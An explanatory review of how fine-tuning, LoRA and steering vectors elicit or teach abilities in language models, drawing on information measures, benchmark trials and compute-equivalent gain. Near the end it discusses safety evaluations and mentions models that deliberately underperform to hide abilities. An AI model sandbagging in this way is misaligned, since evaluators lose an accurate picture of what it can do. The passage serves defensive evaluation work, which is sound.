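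### Excess description length

A parameter count sets only an upper limit on information, because training may not use all the available space. Donoway and colleagues estimate the information directly from the model's losses. The loss on an example is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If p is 1/4, the loss is 2 bits, the length of the shortest code for that answer based on the model's predictions.

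Excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. Suppose a model trains on four examples with losses of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and its final test loss is 0.5. Then

EDL = 4 − 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits

The first term is called the prequential code length, because the model predicts each answer before learning from it. Donoway and colleagues explain it with an example in which Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have the same one. Bob already has the original model, the training recipe and all the questions, but not the answers. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it. Bob decodes it, both train on it, and they repeat this with the next answer. In the example, Alice sends 4 bits in total. Encoding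 four new answers with the finished model would still take 2 bits, so the model has absorbed the other 2.

Bob is given the questions, so EDL measures only the information in the answers. It excludes any information in the choice of questions, even if choosing them well took expertise.

The result also depends on the training algorithm. Suppose a model trains on the same four examples with a lower learning rate, so that the losses fall more slowly, through 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.75. If further passes through the data bring the test loss down to 0.5 as before, EDL is 5.25 − 2 = 3.25 bits. This model appears to have learned over 60% more than the first, although both reach the same test loss. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable because some algorithms do extract information more efficiently. They advise keeping the algorithm fixed in comparisons.

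### What the measure counts

EDL counts only what generalises. Suppose 100 questions have four options each and the answers are random. Each answer takes 2 bits to encode, and the finished model still needs 2 bits for a new one, so EDL is 200 − 100 × 2 = 0, even if the model has memorised all 100 answers. If memorising makes the model overconfident and raises its test loss to 2.3 bits, EDL falls to 200 − 100 × 2.3 = −30. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL can't be negative on average, but only for training that never increases the expected test loss.

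What counts as generalisation depends on how we define the task, so the same edit can have different EDLs. A ReFT edit memorised 128 random tokens. If the task is to continue random strings, its EDL would be about zero. If the task is to recite that particular string, the test repeats the training example, and the EDL is at least about 1,900 bits.

One example can supply many bits even when its answer is yes or no, as Donoway and colleagues also argue, but only if the answer is surprising. Suppose a model considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain question. Seeing "yes" identifies the rule, which is worth log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The model gave "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so its loss is also 10 bits. But "yes" would almost never come up. On average, a yes-or-no answer can't supply more than one bit about the rule, so Donoway and colleagues are wrong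 to say that this average can be as large as the full uncertainty about the rule. Their formal result avoids the problem only because its two assumptions can't both hold unless there are as many possible answers as rules.

If each answer in the example instead rules out half of the remaining rules, ten answers at one bit each will identify the right one. For an ideal Bayesian learner, EDL approaches −log₂ of the probability the learner initially gave the correct rule. A rule given a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about 10 bits, and one given a one-in-a-million chance takes about 20. Neural networks aren't ideal Bayesian learners, but the comparison explains why a few bits can bring out a complex skill. The bits only have to select the skill from behaviours already plausible under the model, rather than describe it in full.

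Answer formats complicate the measurement because a model has to learn to write "The answer is 12" as well as to calculate 12, and the wording is much easier to learn. Suppose the wording takes 30 bits, all learned in the first ten examples, while the arithmetic takes 3,000 bits and only starts to improve after 100 examples. EDL per example is then 3 bits after ten examples, 0.3 after 100 and about 3 after 1,000. Someone who stopped at 100 would see the information per example falling and might conclude that the model already knew the arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. This matters especially for the mathematics results, since much of the apparent gain on GSM8K came from models learning to put their answers in a box.

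### Elicitation and teaching in experiments

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to fine-tuning on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction-following and multi-step reasoning. The models included Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter model named after TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Donoway and colleagues give the main numbers in their theoretical paper.

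When fine-tuning elicited an ability, EDL per token fell steadily as the training set grew, because the first examples did most of the work. When it taught a new ability, EDL per token rose at first. Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with a model of a task made up of K separate concepts, where each example covers one concept at random and saves Δ bits on later examples of the same concept. After n examples,

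EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts worth 4 bits each, EDL per example is 0.7 bits after 50 examples, peaks at 1.2 after about 180, and falls to 0.4 after 1,000. Early on, the model has seen too few concepts to do well on new questions. Later, most examples cover concepts it already knows.

The experiments include two good controls. Shuffling the answers brought EDL nearly to zero, so the measure doesn't simply reflect the amount of training. Teaching models a prerequisite first, such as multiplication written with operators, made the target task look elicited rather than taught and cut the information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100. The second control is the best evidence for the method because the researchers knew what the model had learned beforehand, whereas nobody is as certain about skills a model picked up in pretraining.

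Donoway and colleagues also use the measure to predict when LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning. They put the threshold at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for elicitation and 1 bit for teaching. A LoRA with 100,000 parameters should therefore start to fall behind between 1,000 and 10,000 bits when it elicits an ability, and only beyond 100,000 bits when it teaches one.

It is odd that the limit is lower for elicitation, since a parameter can store the same amount of information either way. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this capacity by training LoRAs on random token sequences of 704 bits each. On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, the LoRAs stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. On two Qwen2.5 models, the smallest LoRAs stored at least 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. The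 limit for teaching is of the same order as this storage limit, but the limit for elicitation is at least 20 times lower. Something other than storage must limit elicitation, perhaps that a small update can't always make the right change. Donoway and colleagues leave the cause open. Anyone using these limits first needs to know whether the task is elicitation or teaching.

Other estimates of LoRA's capacity are much lower. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) reports that LoRAs on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter when they learned which identifiers, such as book numbers, belonged to a list. The task may not have required the LoRAs to store as much as they could. LoRA's capacity rarely seems to limit ordinary fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that LoRA kept a median of 98% of full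 fine-tuning's gain while training 3% to 13% as many parameters.

Tan and colleagues also attached the same LoRA to a model with random weights, where it initially stored 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained model. Whatever the LoRA did, the random model could not give any token much more than about 2% probability. After they trained one extra number to scale the outputs, the LoRA stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model, slightly more than on the pretrained model with the same adjustment. As with the reprogrammed image networks, most of the apparent benefit of pretraining came from the random network being badly scaled.

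Pretraining therefore reduces how much information an edit needs to store for a useful task, which is the quantity EDL is meant to measure. It doesn't give the edit more room to store arbitrary information.

### Larger models need less

If elicitation depends on what a model already knows, larger models should need less training to show a skill. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 solutions written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 substantially improved the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct model, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse.

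A larger model also has more parameters to train, which could explain the difference. The researchers tested this by training a rank-1 LoRA on the 32-billion-parameter model. The LoRA had about 10 million parameters, which is 0.03% as many as the full model and less than 1% as many as the smallest model, but it still produced large gains. The number of trainable parameters therefore can't be the whole explanation.

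Twenty-nine examples may still contain a lot of information. If each solution were 5,000 tokens long and carried one bit per token, they would supply 145,000 bits in total. The larger model may have learned a method from them more quickly, rather than already knowing it.

The small models' results also show a weakness of EDL. Their loss on held-out data improved, so by the formula they probably absorbed some generalisable information, yet their reasoning scores barely rose or fell. They may have learned to write like R1 without learning to reason like it, and a loss measured over whole solutions doesn't separate the two.

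The small models may have had the ability despite their failure on 29 solutions. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained a lot from reward-trained steering vectors, so long solutions from a much stronger model may be a poor way to elicit a small model's ability.

Morris and colleagues found the same trend with reinforcement learning: larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95% of their best performance. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered 66% of the gap with 13 trained parameters, while the 3-billion-parameter one recovered 29% with 16. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was trained further in mathematics, recovered only 29% with 196 parameters, compared with 87% for the general-purpose model of the same size. If the number of parameters needed measured only missing ability, the mathematics model should have needed fewer. It started with a surprisingly low 65.5% on GSM8K, so part of the reinforcement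 learning may have taught it to follow the expected format.

### Applying the measures to steering vectors

EDL is defined in terms of losses and a training algorithm, not weights, so researchers could calculate it for any edit they train on labelled answers, including ReFT. A vector computed from contrasting prompts has no training loss to add up. The theory doesn't yet cover reward-trained vectors either, since Donoway and colleagues developed it for supervised fine-tuning and write that reinforcement learning needs further work.

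Even without the losses, we can estimate an upper bound on EDL for ReFT's commonsense results. If the model's initial predictions were no worse than chance, the training answers supplied at most 0.16 bits per trained parameter. That is well below the LoRA limit for teaching, which may be why ReFT could match LoRA.

The few-parameter results also make the success of steering vectors on mathematics less surprising. The vectors for Qwen2.5-1.5B contain 43,000 numbers in total, which is in or above the range where randomly chosen weights recover 95% of the gap. TinyLoRA gets most of the gain from 196 weight parameters. So matching full fine-tuning with 43,000 numbers doesn't require anything special about editing activations, and it fits the view that this kind of training mostly elicits existing ability.

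How much an edit can store depends on where its parameters act as well as how many it has. Tan and colleagues found that LoRAs on MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much as LoRAs of the same size on attention layers. Prompt tuning, which trains vectors placed before the text, stored only 0.19 bits per parameter, about a sixteenth of what a LoRA of the same size stored. Prompt tuning isn't steering, and this was a single run, but the result suggests that limits measured on LoRA overstate what an edit made of vectors can hold. The ReFT edits that memorised random tokens stored 0.5 to 0.75 bits per parameter, also well below LoRA.

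The training signal probably matters as much for vectors as it does for weights. Tan and colleagues trained the same LoRA on three-digit addition, using either worked answers or rewards. Both methods raised Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 77% to about 94%. They then measured how much better each LoRA predicted its own training answers than new ones. This information, which EDL leaves out because it doesn't generalise, came to about 193 bits for training on answers and about 57 bits for training on rewards.

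The contrast was sharper in a second task, where they planted secret codes. Training on answers stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a code and so was almost never rewarded. A steering vector trained by reward should face the same limit, whatever its capacity, which is further evidence that the mathematics vectors mostly elicited existing ability.

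### A matter of degree

Donoway and colleagues describe elicitation and teaching as two regimes with qualitatively different signatures, but their own model of concepts suggests a gradual change between them. Suppose a model already knows 90 of the 100 concepts. In the formula, 10 replaces K in front of the bracket but not inside it. EDL per example still rises and peaks after about 180 examples, as it does in teaching, but the peak is 0.12 bits instead of 1.2 and the total is 40 bits instead of 400. The measurement would be the same whether we called this teaching ten concepts or eliciting a nearly complete skill.

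The boundary between eliciting and adding capability is therefore better treated as a scale. In the multiplication experiments, changing only what the model knew beforehand moved one task along this scale by a factor of 10 to 100. Tasks near either end are easy to classify. An edit to thirteen parameters that recovers most of a gain elicits it, and an edit that makes the model recite a random string adds the string. A LoRA that needs a few thousand bits to teach a model to combine two skills it already has falls in between, and any threshold there would be a convention.

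For safety evaluations, it may be enough to ask how much data and computing power someone would need to bring out a dangerous ability, whatever we call that process. But EDL averages over all test questions, which can hide a rare ability. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule saving 1 bit on 1% of questions improves the average by only about 0.01 bits per example. An evaluator testing for a skill that matters only in unusual cases would have to measure those cases separately.

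## Better top performance or cheaper customisation

An edit can be worth making whether it elicits an ability or adds one. Its value depends on how it compares with the best alternative, which might be a good prompt, ordinary fine-tuning or a stronger model. Steering research could matter in three ways. It could raise the capability frontier, the best performance that any available system reaches by any method, by bringing out abilities that prompts and fine-tuning miss in the strongest models. It could replace fine-tuning at lower cost. Or it could help developers train better models by showing them what training changes inside a model. So far, the evidence is strongest for replacing fine-tuning at lower cost.

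### Steering towards a concept

If editing activations reached abilities that instructions can't, steering should often beat a good prompt. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on the simple task of getting a model to work a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. It used sets of 500 concepts and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The trained methods had 144 examples per concept, half of which contained it. For each concept, the prompting baseline put an instruction written by another language model before the user's request.

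A language model then graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it used the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, their harmonic mean, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. A method that forces the concept into every sentence but produces nonsense therefore scores badly.

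| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and to steer) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Vector trained on the examples | 0.04 | 0.02 |

On the smaller model, LoReFT matched prompting and beat both kinds of weight training, although Wu and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts per set. On the larger model, prompting did much better than every other method. The larger model is probably better at following instructions, which leaves less for steering to improve.

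The contrastive vectors did badly even though they pointed in a sensible direction. When Wu and colleagues used them to detect whether a passage contained the concept, the vectors did slightly better than asking a language model. Recognising a concept in the activations is a different problem from producing good text about it. The last row is harder to explain, because vectors trained by reward matched full tuning on mathematics. The result probably depends heavily on how researchers train and scale the vector.

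AxBench measures control, and all of these models can already write about the Golden Gate Bridge. It is therefore more relevant to customising models than to raising top scores. Still, the comparison was large, and a good prompt beat, on average, both of the activation methods that the team behind it had invented.

### The trial on Gemini

The most direct test on a large commercial model was Google DeepMind's attempt to improve Gemini 1.5 with trained steering vectors, which Turner and Kurzeja described in 2025. They wanted to know whether steering could outperform prompting and fine-tuning, and whether it needed less data.

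BiDPO trains a steering vector so that adding it makes the correct answer more likely and subtracting it makes that answer less likely. Researchers used it to train vectors on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points from about 75%. Putting the same 256 questions in the prompt added only 4 points, while LoRA added about 18. A vector trained for one step on a single question raised accuracy by more than 10 points. One question can't teach a model much about popular misconceptions, so the vector must have elicited some existing ability.

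Google then updated the model, and steering lost its advantage. The vector still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but putting 256 examples in the prompt now gave 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. With 256 test questions, the standard error on a score of 92.6% is about 1.6 points, so the gap to 95% isn't decisive. Training on a single question no longer helped. A team inside Google had preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt, but reversed its preference after the update. Turner and Kurzeja call the result "largely negative".

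In hindsight, they think the first version was unusually poor at learning from examples in its prompt. If so, the vector elicited an ability that prompts couldn't elicit in that version, and an ordinary update then made it available through a good prompt. Steering may often have this kind of temporary advantage. AxBench gives similar evidence, since prompting improved much more than steering did between the smaller and larger Gemma models.

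The trial also shows that steering results can mislead. The vector appeared to raise one score on HaluEval, a test of whether a model can spot invented answers, from 25% to 56%. Turner and Kurzeja later found that a data error had swapped the right and wrong answers. If each question had two options, true accuracy had fallen from 75% to 44%. They also came to doubt TruthfulQA, because a vector could score well by learning superficial patterns in the options.

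### Mathematics on RealControlBench

The mathematics results in earlier sections came from vectors trained on thousands of problems. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors built from only 160 MATH500 problems, on three newer or better-known models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each problem, the researchers recorded the model's activations on a correct solution by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and on the model's own attempt. They used several methods to turn the differences into a steering direction. They chose the layer and strength on 60 other problems, then tested these settings, without changing them, on the remaining 280 problems and on two competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

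The table gives percent accuracy, with the lowest and highest scores among the steering methods in the last column.

| Model | Test | No steering | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 81.4 | 79.3 | 82.9–84.3 |
| | AMC 2023 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 57.5–60.0 |
| | AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 10.0–26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 48.6 | 52.1 | 46.1–51.8 |
| | AMC 2023 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 27.5–35.0 |
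| | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.3–10.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | MATH500 | 50.4 | 47.9 | 49.6–51.1 |
| | AMC 2023 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 12.5–15.0 |
| | AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On MATH500, the best method for each model gained 0.7 to 3.2 points, or two to nine problems out of 280. All five methods raised Qwen's MATH500 score, so that gain is probably real, but none improved its AMC score.

Qwen's jump on AIME from 10.0% to 26.7% is the most impressive result in the table but one of the least reliable, because with only 30 problems it is a change from 3 correct answers to 8. The five steering methods scored 3, 7, 8, 5 and 7, an average of 6, and the prompt also scored 6. If Qwen's true rate were 20% with steering, with the prompt or with neither, it would score 3 or fewer in about 12% of runs and 8 or more in about 24%. An unlucky run without steering and a lucky one with it would then explain the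 whole difference.

Even the best of these scores, the steered Qwen3-8B's 84.3% on MATH500, is far from the frontier. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 94.0% on the full set in Venhoff and colleagues' tests. The set-ups differ, but someone who wanted the better score would use the distilled model.

No AI company seems to have published evidence that steering raised a deployed model's best score. Companies don't publish everything, so this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The Gemini trial is the closest public case, and in that trial the alternatives caught up with steering.

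Steering that only elicits existing ability could still raise top scores, though, if it made models regularly produce the correct solutions that Yue and colleagues found to be rare in base models.

### What steering does to other abilities

Even when steering achieves its goal, it can damage other abilities. In AxBench, raising the steering strength made every method worse at following the user's request. Cai and colleagues tried to shorten models' reasoning while keeping the answers correct. On the Llama model, the strongest steering method shortened the reasoning by 23%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. Asking the model for shorter reasoning cut the length by 30%, and accuracy was 47.2%.

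Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured this trade-off by setting a limit on the damage in advance. Raj computed contrastive vectors for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the strength that changed it most without lowering accuracy too far on three tests of knowledge, science and common sense. The limit was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To count as acceptable, a setting had to satisfy

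L ≥ −limit

on each test, where L is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. Raj then froze the settings and checked them on new questions. With four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more of a behaviour or less), there were 56 cases.

| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable setting | Still worked on new questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
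| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The changes in behaviour held up well on new questions, averaging about 12 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Most of the failures came from the limit on damage.

The 1-point row exaggerates the problem, because a vector can fail a 1-point limit through the width of the confidence interval alone. Suppose a vector flips the result on 10% of 1,500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Average accuracy doesn't change, but the standard error is √(0.10 / 1,500) ≈ 0.8 points, so the interval extends to about −1.6 points and the vector fails. Raj also notes that the low figure may partly reflect this cautious test.

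The damage outside the three protected tests is more worrying. With the settings chosen for a 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Passing a few general tests evidently doesn't show that a steered model has kept its other skills.

Raj's vectors change dispositions, and a vector trained to improve a skill might do less harm. But Turner and Kurzeja's vector, which slightly improved TruthfulQA scores, also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, when the model reasoned step by step. They concluded that a real product would need conditional steering, which switches the vector on only for suitable requests. A company that sells a general assistant won't accept worse performance on everything else for a narrow gain.

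### Measuring gains in training compute

A 3-point gain on one test and a 10-point gain on another are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed translating both into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

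CEG = C′ / C

C is the original model's training compute. C′ is the training compute that a model of the same kind would need to reach the improved score without the technique. A CEG of 5 means that the technique raises the score on that test as much as training with five times the compute would.

One of their examples is chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model worked solutions so that it writes out its reasoning. On GSM8K, this prompt improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both versions on the same amount of text, so compute was proportional to size, and the CEG is 540 / 62 ≈ 9. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains above 5 for most of the techniques they reviewed, but they took the numbers from other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate.

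For steering vectors, the result of the same calculation depends heavily on the baseline. With reward-trained vectors, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 36.4% on six harder mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.2% untuned. The untuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 26.1%. If Alibaba trained both models on the same amount of text, the vectors were worth more than a doubling of compute. If each further doubling adds the same 1.9 points, their 12.2-point gain equals over six doublings, or more than 60 times the compute. But a fully tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.1%, so against that baseline the vectors have a CEG slightly below 1.

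The figure of 60 mostly shows that an untuned model's score is a poor measure of its ability. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high CEG may mean only that extra training compute does little for the score being measured. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) supports this with data from many models. The best scores that models reach after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) rise steadily with pretraining compute. Scores before post-training often don't, and larger base models sometimes do worse than smaller ones. A fair CEG for steering therefore compares it with a well-tuned model. That CEG is about 1, so steering is useful only if it costs less than tuning.

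### What gets cheaper

Steering saves the most on storage. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight takes up 16 GB. One steering vector per layer adds up to 131,072 numbers, or about 260 KB at the same precision, which is about 60,000 times less. A company with 1,000 customers would need 16 TB to store a fully tuned copy of the model for each of them. With steering, it could store one shared copy and about 260 MB of vectors.

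LoRA already provides most of this saving. A small LoRA like the one described in the first section, with rank 8 on one matrix per layer, takes about 4 MB, so 1,000 of them take about 4 GB, a quarter of the size of the model they share. LoReFT is 15 to 65 times smaller than LoRA, but this also saves little storage because LoRAs are already small.

Adding the vectors takes almost no extra compute when the model runs. It requires 131,072 additions per token, compared with roughly 8 billion multiplications for the model itself, about one per weight. A server can also process many customers' requests together on one copy of the weights, adding each customer's vectors only to that customer's requests.

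Steering can be much cheaper to run than a long prompt. If each of the 256 examples in the Gemini trial took 100 tokens, the prompt would add 25,600 tokens to every request. A steering vector adds none, and on the updated Gemini it came within 2.4 points of the long prompt. Providers can narrow the cost difference, but not remove it, by reusing the calculations for a prompt that never changes. Steering saves almost nothing compared with a one-line instruction.

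Training savings depend on the step. Take the three main ones in training by reward:

- **Memory for the updates.** The usual training algorithm stores a gradient and two running averages for every number it trains. At 16 bits each, that is 3 × 16 GB = 48 GB for full tuning and less than 1 MB for the vectors. The weights themselves still have to fit in memory in both cases.
- **Calculating the updates.** A layer that computes y = Wx needs one multiplication by W on the way forward. On the way back, it needs a second of similar size to pass the error signal to earlier layers and a third to work out how W should change. Training vectors skips the third, so it does about a third less arithmetic in this step.
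- **Generating attempts.** The model has to write its solutions whatever researchers are training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sinii and colleagues generated 64 attempts per problem both for full tuning and for the vectors.

Suppose one forward pass over all the attempts takes 1 unit of computation. Generating the attempts takes 1 unit, and the update takes 3 for full tuning or 2 for vectors, so the total is 4 units for full tuning and 3 for vectors. The time saving is probably smaller, because models generate text one token at a time, which uses the hardware inefficiently. If generation takes 70% of the time in full tuning, vectors save a third of the remaining 30%, or 10% of the total time. These estimates assume both methods need the same number of training steps.

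Contrastive vectors avoid nearly all of this computation because they need only a few hundred forward passes, but they scored about a quarter as high as prompting in AxBench. Every method still requires collecting examples, writing a checker and testing for side effects. Steering may require more testing, because Raj found damage outside the protected tests.

Cheaper customisation would most benefit a company that maintains many specialised versions of one model, or a researcher with a single graphics card. It would hardly change what a leading developer can afford. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the computing cost of fine-tuning was typically less than 1% of the original training cost. The share is probably higher now, because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

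### Learning how to train

Research on what reinforcement learning changes could have a larger effect if it made training more efficient. In Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid, the base model recovered much of a reasoning model's advantage when it had help choosing its next step. Perhaps developers could teach that choice directly, with a smaller component or fewer examples, instead of updating every weight over millions of attempts.

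Such a discovery is worth more when reinforcement learning takes a larger share of total compute. If that share is s and the discovery saves a fraction f of it, the developer can train the same model with 1 − sf of the compute, which is equivalent to having 1 / (1 − sf) times the compute. With f = 50%, the factor is 1.05 if s = 10% and 1.33 if s = 50%.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) provides the closest evidence that it has worked. The study tested Lambert's 2025 "elicitation theory", which is that the base model determines most of what the final model can achieve and post-training brings it out. Base models with only light supporting software already solved many agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Given enough attempts, they often solved more of these tasks than their post-trained versions did. Agentic tasks had looked like a probable exception to the theory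 because pretraining text contains few examples of them.

This extends Yue and colleagues' finding from mathematics and programming to tool use. Training makes a model more reliable on some tasks but leaves it unable to do others. The study calls this loss a tax, and it grew with model size. A modified training method, PTGS, reduced the loss and improved accuracy. Developers who measure how much of the base model's ability survives training may therefore be able to train better models, and this would apply to the strongest models as well.

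However, the measurement came from sampling many attempts, not from steering. Steering research has no comparable success yet. A convincing one would be using a finding about activations to change a training method so that it beats the standard method at the same compute. No developer seems to have published such a comparison.

Knowing what the base model can already reach would also help a developer choose a method. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the common contrast between supervised training and reinforcement learning matters less than whether training makes reachable behaviour more likely or extends what the model can reach. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify behaviour it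 already had. If steering vectors match full tuning on a task, that is an inexpensive sign that the model could already reach most of the behaviour and that the developer may not need costly demonstrations.

### Released models and safety evaluations

Elicitation can matter a great deal even if it never improves on the best available performance. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't take them back, and people can apply any technique that researchers discover later. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. Fine-tuning at 1% of that would cost $500,000, and at 0.01%, the low end of their range, it would cost $5,000, which far more people can afford. Reward-trained vectors improved Qwen2.5-14B without raising the best available score, but the gains matter to anyone whose computer can't run a bigger model.

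Steering requires access to a model's activations. People who use a model through a company's servers can prompt it, but they can't steer it unless the company lets them. The risk from steering therefore comes mainly from open weights, stolen weights and the developer's own staff.

Evaluators have to consider what a model could do after such improvements, as well as what it does when tested. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. One way to choose the size of the buffer is to use CEG. If a developer expects later techniques to improve a model as much as five times the training compute would, and thinks a model trained with 100 units of compute would be dangerous, it should introduce the measures at 20 units. Any single figure would be a rough guess, because a technique's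 CEG varies so much between tasks.

Developers' plans are often vague about post-training improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 25% on how it accounts for them. The framework acknowledged the uncertainty but didn't give the size of any buffer. The review adds that reasoning models make the problem harder, because users can often improve them just by using more compute on each question.

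A test of dangerous ability should measure what the best available technique brings out. No steering method led consistently across RealControlBench, and prompting lowered Qwen's MATH500 score while steering raised it, so evaluators should try several methods. They should choose the best one on one set of questions and report its score on another. Prompts usually beat steering, but evaluators should still try steering because a model that hides its ability may ignore a prompt. Tan and colleagues' edit restored most of what their deliberately underperforming models were hiding. In the Gemini trial, the method that brought out the most ability changed between two versions of the same model, so evaluators have to repeat the search after each update.
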